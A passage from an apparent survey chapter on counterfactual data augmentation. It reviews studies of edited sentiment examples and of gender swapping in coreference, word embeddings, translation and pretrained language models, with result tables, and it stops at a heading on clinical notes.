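The looser edits were better than the automatic minimal ones on all three sources, but only slightly better than no edits. Human edits, although minimal, were clearly better than the looser ones on Twitter and about as good elsewhere. The looser edits probably did better than the automatic minimal ones partly because more of them changed the sentiment. Howard and colleagues checked 50 of their own edits and found that only about half had changed it, and the minimal systems succeeded even less often.

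Allowing looser rewritings did not always improve results. Among several rewritings of the same sentence, those closer to the original gave better results on Twitter and Amazon and almost the same results on Yelp. Removing the requirement that a rewriting mention the same things as the original lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary film reviews.

Under the Gaussian model, there might be a best edit distance because a larger edit changes more of the causal features but is also more likely to change the spurious ones. If an edit moved every feature to the average of the opposite class, the result would be an ordinary example of that class. The training set would then have the same correlations as before, including the one between the spurious features and the label.

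Language models can now write edits in large numbers, but they share some habits with human editors. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit sentences in six languages. The models often just added a word such as "not", which frequently left the label unchanged. When the original NLI training pairs were all in English, adding the edits raised a multilingual BERT's accuracy on English by 1 to 3 points but lowered it in most tests on the other languages. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that augmenting with these edits doesn't reliably improve performance or robustness.

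More control over the edits can help, at least on tests made of similar pairs. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about one aspect of a product or service, such as a restaurant's food but not its staff. Accuracy on counterfactual test pairs was 62.8% without augmentation, 64.1% with edits based on a list of sentiment words, and 68.7% with edits from a plain prompt to a language model. It reached 74.6% with the paper's own method, which constrains and checks each edit. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences rose much less, from 87.2% to 88.4%. Neither test measures performance on text from a new source.

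Other methods narrow the edits on purpose. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a language model to change words in the parts of speech that matter most to a classifier's accuracy, then uses the results for contrastive training. This makes edits more likely to reach features the classifier uses, but they may miss causal features it has not yet learned to use, which a wider range of edits should reveal.

Edited images can lack variety for a related reason. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares edited versions of labelled medical images with entirely new images from a generator. When only a small share of the training images had labels, the edited versions were less diverse, and the new images led to better results. According to the paper, this is because each edit modifies an existing labelled image, so a small labelled set limits how varied the edits can be.

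## Swapping gendered words in training text

Gender swapping changes a nuisance factor that researchers name in advance. A program exchanges gendered words such as "he" and "she" and adds the altered copy to the training text, keeping any labels unchanged. This is called counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). It is easily confused with counterfactually augmented data (CAD), in which people edit a text such as a film review to flip its label, and so have to find the words that determine the label.

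The shortcut here is a stereotype, such as associating executives with men. Suppose a training text has 100 sentences about executives, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". Copying each sentence with the pronoun swapped adds 80 with "she" and 20 with "he". The combined text has 100 of each, so it gives a model no basis for learning the stereotype.

### Measuring bias by the effect of a swap

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, use the same intervention to measure bias and to reduce it. One of their tasks is coreference resolution, which means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. They fill templates such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late" with an occupation o, swap the pronoun, and compare the model's scores s for linking the occupation to the pronoun:

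bias(o) = average over templates of [s(with "he") − s(with "she")]

aggregate bias = average over occupations of |bias(o)|.

The absolute value prevents a bias towards male engineers from cancelling a bias towards female nurses. For a language model, s is the log-probability the model assigns to the occupation after a phrase such as "He is a". This measures how the pronoun affects the occupation's probability, not how common each pronoun is.

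### Which "her", and whose name

Lu and colleagues picked more than 100 word pairs by hand, including king and queen, actor and actress, and waiter and waitress. Their naive rule replaces every listed word with its partner.

Consider the sentence "Mary is a skilled engineer, and her team trusts her." The first "her" is possessive and should become "his", while the second is an object pronoun and should become "him". A rule with a single replacement for "her" produces either "his team trusts his" or "him team trusts him". (The printed word list leaves out "her", "his" and "him", although the paper's text includes them.)

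The grammar-aware rule also uses part-of-speech tags to check whether "her" is possessive or an object, and coreference information to check whether a gendered word refers to someone with a proper name. It leaves such words unchanged, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth", and the sentence about Mary stays the same. If that sentence began with "The engineer is skilled" instead, the rule would correctly produce "his team trusts him".

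Lu and colleagues tested two coreference models and a small language model. In the table, F1 is out of 100, and a lower perplexity means better prediction of unseen text. The bias scores are not comparable between the two tasks.

| Model | Training text | Aggregate bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference model | Original | 3.00 | F1 67.2 |
| First coreference model | With grammar-aware swaps | 1.03 | F1 67.4 |
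| Second coreference model | Original | 2.95 | F1 69.1 |
| Second coreference model | With grammar-aware swaps | 0.93 | F1 69.0 |
| Language model | Original | 0.054 | Perplexity 83.4 |
| Language model | With grammar-aware swaps | 0.029 | Perplexity 84.0 |
| Language model | With naive swaps | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.6 |

Swapping removed about two-thirds of the bias in coreference with almost no downside. The language model had little bias to begin with. Its log-probability difference of 0.054 means an occupation was only about 5.5% more likely after one pronoun than after the other.

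The naive rule reduced the language model's bias more than the grammar-aware rule did. Lu and colleagues expected the naive rule to do well because their measure of bias uses the same swap. The grammar-aware rule also balances the text less because of its exception for names. If half of the 80 sentences with "he" and half of the 20 with "she" name the executive, the original and augmented sentences together include 130 with "he" and 70 with "she". The male share falls from 80% to 65% instead of 50%.

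The main alternative at the time was to remove gender from a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Removing it after training raised the language model's perplexity from 83 to 1,128. In the second coreference model, combining this removal with swapping reversed the bias, so the model favoured women.

### A test with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, independently developed gender swapping and tested it on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences they wrote using 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist because he needed an address." The pronoun's gender never helps identify the person it refers to. The correct pairing of pronoun and occupation matches the stereotype, based on US employment statistics, in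 half of the sentences and contradicts it in the other half.

The models were trained on OntoNotes, a standard dataset from which they could learn gender stereotypes. Over 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

Zhao and colleagues first replaced names with codes. They then asked crowdworkers to rewrite gendered phrases for the opposite gender and made rules from the most common replacements, using part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" becomes "his" or "him". Their procedure turns the example into "E1 is a skilled engineer, and his team trusts him."

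The table gives a neural coreference system's F1 scores on the sentences in the development half of WinoBias that require world knowledge to resolve.

| Training data | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced with codes | 73.5 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Codes and gender swapping | 65.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Codes, swapping and debiased word embeddings | 63.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

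Swapping reduced the gap from 26.6 points to 5.9. The system's embeddings still carried stereotypes because they came from other, unswapped text. When the researchers also treated the embeddings, the gap fell to 1.1 points.

The system's score fell on sentences that fit the stereotype and rose about as much on sentences that contradicted it. The average stayed near 63, so the system became no better at resolving pronouns overall. Nearly all of the small loss on OntoNotes came from removing names, perhaps because a name like "Mary" helps identify who "she" is.

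### Swapping first names as well

Both treatments of names have drawn objections. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that real text contains names, so a model trained on anonymised text still encounters their gender correlations in use. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) objects to leaving named people unchanged, because if a text describes Tom as a successful and powerful executive, the grammar-aware rule copies the stereotype intact. The paper says this strengthens the association, but the rest of the text is duplicated too, so its relative strength stays the same.

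Their remedy is to swap first names, using US Social Security records of how many boys and girls received each name. A good partner has to match in two respects:

- **Frequency.** If the common name James became the rare name Sybil, then Sybil would appear almost entirely in contexts taken from James and would act as a new marker of masculinity.
- **Gender-specificity.** If Taylor, which both sexes use, became John, some male Taylors would turn into Johns and their gender would not change.

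The program plots each name by its male and female counts, then pairs 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones to minimise the total distance between partners. Software that recognises names keeps the program from swapping "rose" when it means the flower. If Mary's partner were James, the example would become "James is a skilled engineer, and his team trusts him."

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also replace text instead of adding copies. Adding a swapped copy of every document would make almost every word count even and leave no word that occurs only once, unlike natural text. They instead swap each document with probability 0.5 and keep only the result. Swapping whole documents keeps a person's gender consistent across sentences. In the executive example, the method again gives an expected 50 sentences of each gender, without doubling the text.

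They trained word embeddings on the Gigaword news corpus and on Wikipedia, then measured whether words for mathematics or science were closer to male words than words for the arts were. In the table, 0 means no difference and positive numbers mean a difference in the stereotypical direction.

| Treatment | Maths and art, news | Science and arts, news | Maths and art, Wikipedia | Science and arts, Wikipedia |
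|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Naive swaps added | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Grammar-aware swaps added | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Grammar-aware swaps substituted | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Name swaps added | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Name swaps substituted | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Swapping names made a large difference on news but a much smaller one on Wikipedia. The choice between adding and substituting mattered less. On news, the grammar-aware rule again did worse than the naive one, as we would expect if its exception for names leaves stereotypes in place.

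These scores may understate the improvement. They divide the average difference by the spread of the individual words' associations, so they can stay high even if every association has become weak.

A subtler bias links words that have no gender, such as "football" and "business", because both occur near male words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues grouped the 1,000 most biased words into clusters and measured how closely the clusters matched gender. Substitution that also swapped names reduced the match by 58% on news and 39% on Wikipedia, far more than swapping without names. But a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of biased words on Wikipedia.

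A model should retain some gender information, such as the fact that nephew is to niece as boy is to girl. Embeddings trained on news text got 9.3% of such analogies wrong without treatment, and at least 27.1% wrong after researchers removed a gender direction from them. Swapping gendered words in the training text lowered the error rate.

### Re-inflecting whole sentences

In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so changing "ingeniero" (male engineer) to "ingeniera" in "el ingeniero experto" also requires "la" and "experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, do this in four steps:

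1. Analyse the grammar of the sentence.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other words have to change.
4. Generate the new word forms.

The third step uses a probability model. Let T be the tree of grammatical links between words, p the parts of speech and m the list of grammatical tags, such as "feminine singular". Then

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ),

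where the product runs over the links in the tree and ℓ is the type of link. The factor ψ is large when two linked words have tags that normally occur together, such as a feminine noun and a feminine adjective. The factor φᵢ equals α > 1 if word i keeps its original tag and 1 if it doesn't. A very large α would leave "el" and "experto" masculine, while a small one would allow unnecessary changes.

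The Spanish version of the example is "María es una ingeniera experta, y su equipo confía en ella." Changing the noun to masculine should give "un ingeniero experto". The possessive "su" stays the same because it doesn't show the owner's gender. But "ella" (her) would probably stay feminine, because the model has no coreference information linking it to the engineer. The procedure also leaves María's name unchanged. Zmigrod and colleagues report a similar failure with "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), where the model may change only the first noun.

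Judged against sentences corrected by native speakers, the method produced the right form for 90% of the other words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, counting words that didn't need to change. It found about 74% of the tags that needed to change in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew.

The researchers then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They measured stereotyping by the log-ratio of the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. It fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. If the logarithms are natural, the Spanish model made "el ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) about 41 times as likely as the feminine version before augmentation and about 7 times as likely afterward.

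Naive swapping left this ratio at about 47. (The paper's table reports a larger increase, which its own log-likelihoods don't support.) Naive swapping also made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" about twice as likely as the correct masculine phrase.

### Translation needs a matching pair of edits

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, so an edit to the English side requires a matching edit to the other side. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, thought it too difficult to edit both sides directly. They swapped gendered words in the English using a fixed list from Zhao and colleagues, then translated the result with their existing system. The list doesn't change names, so the example would become "Mary is a skilled engineer, and his team trusts him" before translation.

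They then continued training the system on various sets of sentences. The table shows how often its translations gave people the correct gender on WinoMT, a test that includes the WinoBias sentences.

| Further training | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Original English, machine translations | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Swapped English, machine translations | 63.0% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
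| Original pairs and swapped pairs | 64.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% |
| 388 handwritten pairs | 78.3% | 68.6% | 65.7% |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the swap, which added 3.0 points in German and 2.1 in Spanish but subtracted 0.6 in Hebrew. The biased system itself produced the translations, so if it translates "the engineer finished her work" with a masculine engineer, training on the new pair reinforces the error. The same problem arises when a model that already relies on the background labels edited cow pictures.

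The handwritten sentences all follow the pattern "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", with translations checked by a person. They worked far better, even in a version that left out every profession in the test (71.2%, 64.1% and 56.5%). However, they lowered the quality of ordinary translations by about one to two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

Saunders and Byrne avoided most of this loss by keeping the original system's translation and using a retrained system only to choose among versions of it with different gender endings. With a system trained longer on the handwritten pairs, accuracy reached 81.7%, 68.4% and 63.8%, and BLEU fell by at most 0.2. A later paper, *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023), directly swaps the English pronoun and re-inflects the translation.

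### Where gender is a causal feature

In coreference resolution, gender is sometimes informative rather than a nuisance. In "Mary told John that she was late", the pronoun's gender determines who was late. Swapping only the pronoun changes the answer from Mary to John. Swapping the names too gives "John told Mary that he was late", where the pronoun still refers to the speaker. A consistent swap breaks the link between gender and occupation but keeps the agreement between name and pronoun. Replacing the names with codes makes the sentence ambiguous.

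In other sentences, no consistent swap works. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who has hot flashes because of menopause, where replacing "she" with "he" produces nonsense.

Suppose a model diagnoses patients with hot flashes, and menopause is the cause for 60 of 100 women and none of 100 men. After adding a gender-swapped copy of each note, the training data contain 200 notes about women and 200 about men, with 60 in each group labeled as menopause. The best prediction is now a 30% chance of menopause for everyone, which is wrong for both sexes. The edit removed a causal feature, as rotating the horses did.

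False statements matter most in language modelling. A classifier may learn something useful from a false sentence with a correct label, but a language model learns to produce the sentence itself. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that only 22 of 500 checked sentences made with a word list (4.4%) were incorrect, mostly because a pronoun no longer matched a name. *Counter-GAP* (2023), which builds a coreference test from swapped texts, discards any that change the correct answer or contradict common knowledge, for example by giving a historical figure the wrong gender.

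### What should stay fixed

A strict counterfactual changes one factor and keeps only what does not depend on it. Menopause depends on sex, so it would have to change. Occupation can also depend on gender, for example through discrimination, so Mary might have had a different career if she had been a man. Swapping gendered words is not a strict counterfactual because it deliberately keeps the occupation fixed. Researchers do this because they don't want the model to learn how occupation depends on gender.

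The data don't determine this choice, since occupation and menopause are both correlated with gender. In the employment figures that Zhao and colleagues used, 90% of US nurses are women, so a model that links "nurse" with "she" has learned a real pattern. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), a separate paper with the same main title as theirs, found that coreference systems' bias towards particular occupations was correlated with employment statistics. To object to such a model, someone has to judge that it should not use the pattern, at least when the sentence itself shows who "she" is.

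Hall Maudslay and colleagues raise the same question about indirect associations. "Engineer" and "car" may both occur near male words, but they are also related for reasons other than gender, so removing every association between them would be a mistake.

Methods differ on whether to swap names. Lu and colleagues leave named people unchanged, which preserves true statements about Queen Elizabeth but also stereotypes in sentences about people with names like Tom and Mary. Swapping names addresses those stereotypes but creates more false sentences about real people. Those errors may matter little for word embeddings, which record general associations, but more for a language model that people ask about facts.

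### The limits of word pairs

Some of Lu and colleagues' word pairs change more than gender. Their list matches "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", although these are different jobs. It also matches "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this treats "manager" as a male word, although people now use it for both sexes, so the swap may reinforce the stereotype it should remove.

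Some gendered words have no counterpart to swap in. Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention "breastfeed" and "uterus", which a program would leave in place while changing the pronouns around them. A word list can also miss spelling variants, for example by including "mom" but not "mum".

Word pairs such as "he" and "she" also cover only two genders. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) extends the method by adding training sentences with singular "they" to make grammar-correction software less biased against such sentences. Replacing the pronoun is again not enough, because the verb may also have to change, as when "she writes" becomes "they write".

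## Gender swapping in pretrained language models

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained their word embeddings from scratch on swapped text. A pretrained language model such as BERT has already learned from a lot of ordinary text before anyone tries to remove its stereotypes. Suppose that text had 100,000 sentences about executives, 80% of them with "he". Adding 10,000 balanced sentences would only lower that share to 77%. But a neural network doesn't simply count sentences, and text it sees later in training may influence it more than text it saw earlier, so only experiments can show what a little extra training achieves.

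### Swapping throughout pretraining

The most thorough approach is to repeat the pretraining. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, pretrained BERT and a smaller relative, ALBERT, on text that included both the original and the swapped version of each gendered sentence. They compared the results with the public versions of the same models, using four measures:

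- **Coreference.** How strongly the model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation correlates with the share of women in that occupation in US employment statistics.
- **Sentence similarity.** The model rates how similar "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" are to "A nurse is walking". The measure is the correlation between the difference in ratings and the share of women in the occupation.
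- **Biographies.** The model predicts people's occupations from online biographies, a dataset called Bias in Bios. For each occupation, the researchers compare the share of women and of men whom the model classifies correctly. The measure is how steeply this gap rises with the share of women.
- **Completions.** The model fills the gap in sentences such as "The poetess likes to ___". The measure is the average number of completions per sentence pattern that differ significantly by gender.

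On every measure, 0 means no association with gender.

| Measure | BERT, public | BERT, swapped | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Completions after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Completions after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

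Swapping greatly reduced stereotyped associations in sentence similarity and, for ALBERT, in coreference. Accuracy on the three tasks fell by at most one percentage point. The associations grew when the models were fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge sentence similarity, but they stayed weaker in the model pretrained on swapped text.

The measures that improved all use gendered words on the researchers' swap list. Completions after first names, which were not on the list, changed little. The biography test, the only one of the four that uses real text, showed no improvement either. Webster and colleagues warn that the biography dataset contains wrong labels. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would score 0 on the other measures, while equal accuracy on biographies may require knowing that people describe men and women differently.

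Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did better than gender swapping on some measures and required no edits to the text. Training the public BERT model further with more dropout lowered the coreference correlation to 0.10 and the count for first names to 0.7, but coreference accuracy fell from 93% to 88%.

Webster and colleagues also trained the public models further on swapped sentences alone. This changed the measures more but sometimes reversed the stereotype, as we would expect when the originals are left out.

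In another experiment, they continued training BERT on original sentences plus copies in which they had replaced first names beginning with A to M. When they chose the new name's gender at random, the number of gendered completions fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z, which they had left unchanged. They take this as a sign that swapping weakens the link between a context and the general concept of gender. Replacing names with others of the same gender leaves the balance between men and women unchanged, but it also lowered the count for A to M, to 2.5. Part of the reduction must therefore have another cause.

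### Benchmarks of internal bias

Repeating the pretraining takes a lot of compute. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested an approach that needs less compute in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They trained existing BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models for 2,000 more steps each on original and swapped sentences from a tenth of English Wikipedia. They then used three benchmarks to measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's internal representations or word probabilities rather than in its performance on a task.

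The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) resembles the test that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used on word embeddings, but it compares embeddings of whole sentences. For a sentence w about a career or about family, let s(w) be its average similarity to sentences with male words minus its average similarity to sentences with female words. The effect size is

d = (average s for careers − average s for family) / standard deviation of s.

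A value of 0 again means no difference. Other versions of the test compare science with the arts, for example.

Each StereoSet example has a sentence with a gap, such as "Our housekeeper is ___", and three words to fill it: a stereotypical one ("Mexican"), an anti-stereotypical one ("American") and an unrelated one ("computer"). The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful word a higher probability than the unrelated one.

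CrowS-Pairs works similarly but uses pairs of sentences. One sentence expresses a stereotype, for instance about people who live in trailers, and the other replaces "trailers" with "mansions". Again, a score of 50% is ideal.

The table shows the results for gender before and after training on swapped text. Each SEAT figure is the average absolute value of d over six tests.

| Model | SEAT | StereoSet, stereotype score | StereoSet, language modelling score |
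|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 → 0.72 | 60.3% → 59.6% | 84.2% → 83.1% |
| ALBERT | 0.62 → 0.95 | 59.9% → 55.9% | 89.8% → 77.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 → 0.88 | 66.3% → 64.4% | 88.9% → 88.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 62.7% → 64.0% | 91.0% → 90.4% |

Only RoBERTa improved on both measures of bias, and only slightly. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score fell from 57.3% to 56.1% and GPT-2's stayed at 56.9%.

ALBERT's stereotype score improved the most, but ALBERT also became much worse at telling meaningful words from unrelated ones. Meade and colleagues note that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%. A better score can therefore simply mean that the model has become a worse language model.

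The swaps may not have caused these changes. The survey also includes models that trained on Wikipedia for the same number of steps with more dropout and no swapped words. In these models, GPT-2's average SEAT effect also rose to 0.48 and ALBERT's language modelling score fell to 77.1%. The extra training probably caused both changes.

The same doubt applies to GPT-2's apparent improvement on the religious examples in CrowS-Pairs. Its score fell from 62.9% to 51.4% after training on text with religious words such as "church" and "mosque" swapped, and to 52.4% with dropout instead. The benchmark has only 105 religious examples, so the first drop amounts to 12 sentence pairs.

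The benchmarks also give conflicting results for the same model. SEAT detected no significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, while StereoSet gave GPT-2 a higher stereotype score than BERT. Meade and colleagues rate a different method, Self-Debias, as the most effective overall. It prompts a model to write discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt makes more likely. Because Self-Debias leaves the model unchanged, they could not test it with SEAT.

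### More balanced text, but the same errors in applications

Swapping has a clearer effect on the text a model generates. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) applies swapping to distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher was the 12-layer GPT-2, and the student had 6 layers. The paper adds swapped text to the training data and also adjusts the teacher's probabilities. For example, the student learns what follows "She works as a" from a combination of the teacher's predictions for that phrase and for "He works as a".

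They then had each model continue 10,195 sentence beginnings about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who". If m continuations in a group of professions have clearly male wording and f have clearly female wording, the balance score is

min(m/f, f/m),

which is 1 when the two are equally common. The table also gives perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better), a test like SEAT that compares careers and family, and the average gap between men and women in how often a classifier built on the model recognises their occupation from a biography.

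| Training of the student | Balance of generated text | Perplexity | Career and family association | Gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.49 | 40.9 | 0.31 | 0.100 |
| Teacher's probabilities adjusted | 0.57 | 41.1 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| Swapped text added | 0.75 | 40.9 | 0.37 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.90 | 41.7 | 0.53 | 0.102 |

Adding swapped text made the output much more balanced while barely raising perplexity, and doing both worked best. Fine-tuning the 12-layer model on swapped text, without distillation, raised its balance from 0.56 to 0.90 but also raised its perplexity from 25.2 to 28.6.

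Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, also found an effect on generated text. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example and adding random noise. Differential privacy made gender bias worse in their experiments with a small version of GPT-2. They suggest that the limit reduces learning more for less common text, such as sentences that contradict a stereotype.

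In one experiment, private training raised the average difference in toxicity between text generated from male and female prompts from 0.027 to 0.098. Adding swapped text lowered the difference to 0.065, removing about half of the increase. In the main experiments, private training added less bias when more text was swapped. This correlation was −0.97 for bias in the balance of male and female words, but only −0.28 for differences in sentiment.

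More balanced text did not lead to fairer classification. In the distillation experiments, the student with the most balanced output had the strongest association between gender and career, and its gap on biographies was as large as before. The paper cites a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found that bias measures for word embeddings did not correlate with bias in applications. The new results extend this finding to contextual representations, though with only a handful of models.

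The biography result makes sense because the researchers swapped words in the language model's training text but not in the biographies used to train the classifier. Gender and occupation were still correlated in those biographies, so the classifier could learn the shortcut again. Deleting words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies reduced the gap from about 0.10 to 0.066 without lowering accuracy.

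Some benefits carry over to tasks, as Webster and colleagues found with sentence similarity. But a claim that swapping "reduces gender bias" means little unless the task is specified. A better StereoSet score is evidence about the probabilities a model assigns to certain words in certain sentences, and balanced text is evidence about what a model writes. Neither shows that a tool for sorting job applications treats men and women equally. Meade and colleagues note that their three benchmarks can reveal bias but can't show that a model is free of it. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues also found many problems in the benchmarks themselves, including ambiguous examples in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

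### Learned generators in place of word lists

*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* starts from the mistakes that word lists make because they ignore context and leave words out. One list turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses". The paper replaces the list with a model that learns to rewrite text for the other gender. Since nobody had a large collection of correct examples to train it on, the researchers made one:

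1. Swap gendered words and names with the word list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues.
2. Use a language model to find words that look out of place in the result.
3. Have a second language model replace them.
4. Discard texts whose gender, according to a classifier, has not changed.

The generator then learned to produce the corrected text from the original. A second training objective penalised the generator when another classifier still detected the original gender.

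The researchers tested the generator on biographies and on online comments, where the task was to detect toxic language. Perplexity, computed with a small version of GPT-2, estimates how natural the edited text is. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share of true cases that a BERT classifier finds.

| Training text | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, comments | Gap, biographies | Gap, comments |
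|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 100.8 | 0.105 | 0.940 |
| Word list | 72.8 | 104.6 | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| Word list with names | 59.8 | 109.5 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Learned generator | 59.7 | 92.8 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

On biographies, the generator was barely better than the word list with names. On comments, its text was more fluent, but the gap in false alarms was larger, at 0.161 compared with 0.126.

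All three methods reduced the gap on biographies, whereas swapping in the pretraining text did not. We would expect this if the swap has to be applied to the data the classifier learns from. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers sampled both datasets to strengthen the correlation with gender and merged the occupations into two groups. The gap of 0.940 in the comments is therefore weak evidence about ordinary toxicity detection.

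The edited comments had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the originals, which contained many typing and grammar mistakes. The generator had probably corrected some of these mistakes, so its output differed from the originals in more than the intended change of gender. It also changed a "Bachelor of Nursing" into a "Master of Nursing", which left the sentence fluent but factually wrong.

Correcting the training examples mattered more than the second objective. The full method changed the gender of 99% of biographies and resulted in a gap of 0.043. A generator trained directly on the word list's output changed the gender of only 66%, and the gap was 0.097. Removing only the second objective raised the gap to 0.052.

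### Rewriting the context as well

A grammatical swap can still produce unusual text. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that swapped sentences differ too much from a model's pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on them damages the model's command of language. Their method swaps the gendered words, then has Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model, rephrase each sentence with more context.

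A final step removes sentences that the smaller model may find hard to learn from. The method samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning. It discards the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.

| Model | Fine-tuning text | StereoSet, stereotype score | StereoSet, language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
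|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.0% | 79.9% | 58.0% |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.6% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| BERT | Swaps with added context | 57.8% | 78.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2% | 77.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-2 | Swaps with added context | 56.1% | 75.3% | 50.8% |

Adding context avoided most of the decline in language modelling that plain swaps caused, and lowered the stereotype score by about one more percentage point. For GPT-2, plain swapping came slightly closer to the ideal on CrowS-Pairs, although Parihar and colleagues say their method beats it on every internal measure. For BERT, their method's advantage over plain swapping appeared only after about 75 to 85 passes through the data.

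In applications, the two methods gave about the same results, except that added context reduced BERT's bias more in sentence similarity. BERT and GPT-2 were both tested on that task, on biographies, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The main comparison also lacks a model trained on sentences rewritten without swapping genders. This control would matter because extra training without swaps changed the scores so much in Meade and colleagues' tests. Scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable either, since untreated GPT-2 has a language modelling score of 77.5% in one and 91.0% in the other. Parihar and colleagues nevertheless list their results beside figures for other methods that match the survey's, and they seem to have switched the GPT-2 figures for Self-Debias and another method.

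The newest model that researchers tried to debias in these experiments was Llama-3.2-1B, released in 2024, and they tested it only on internal measures. It is a base model, so it continues text but has not had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has had that training, but researchers used it only as an editor. The other models they debiased date from 2018 or 2019, and most have fewer than 400 million parameters.

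These results are therefore weak evidence about the chat assistants of 2026. Instruction tuning adds new text after pretraining, much as the biographies did, and that text may restore a stereotype or weaken it further. Comparing two words in a StereoSet sentence also doesn't measure stereotypes in the long answers that assistants give to people's questions.

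## Clinical notes rewritten in another caregiver's style, and the cost of inaccurate rewriting

Converting one doctor's writing style into another's takes more than a word list, unlike swapping "he" for "she". In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) try to do this with hospital records, treating the caregiver who wrote each note as the nuisance factor. Hospitals often send patients with a given condition to the same few caregivers, so a model meant to detect the condition may rely on the caregiver's style instead, which fails at a hospital with different staff.

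### The notes that nobody wrote

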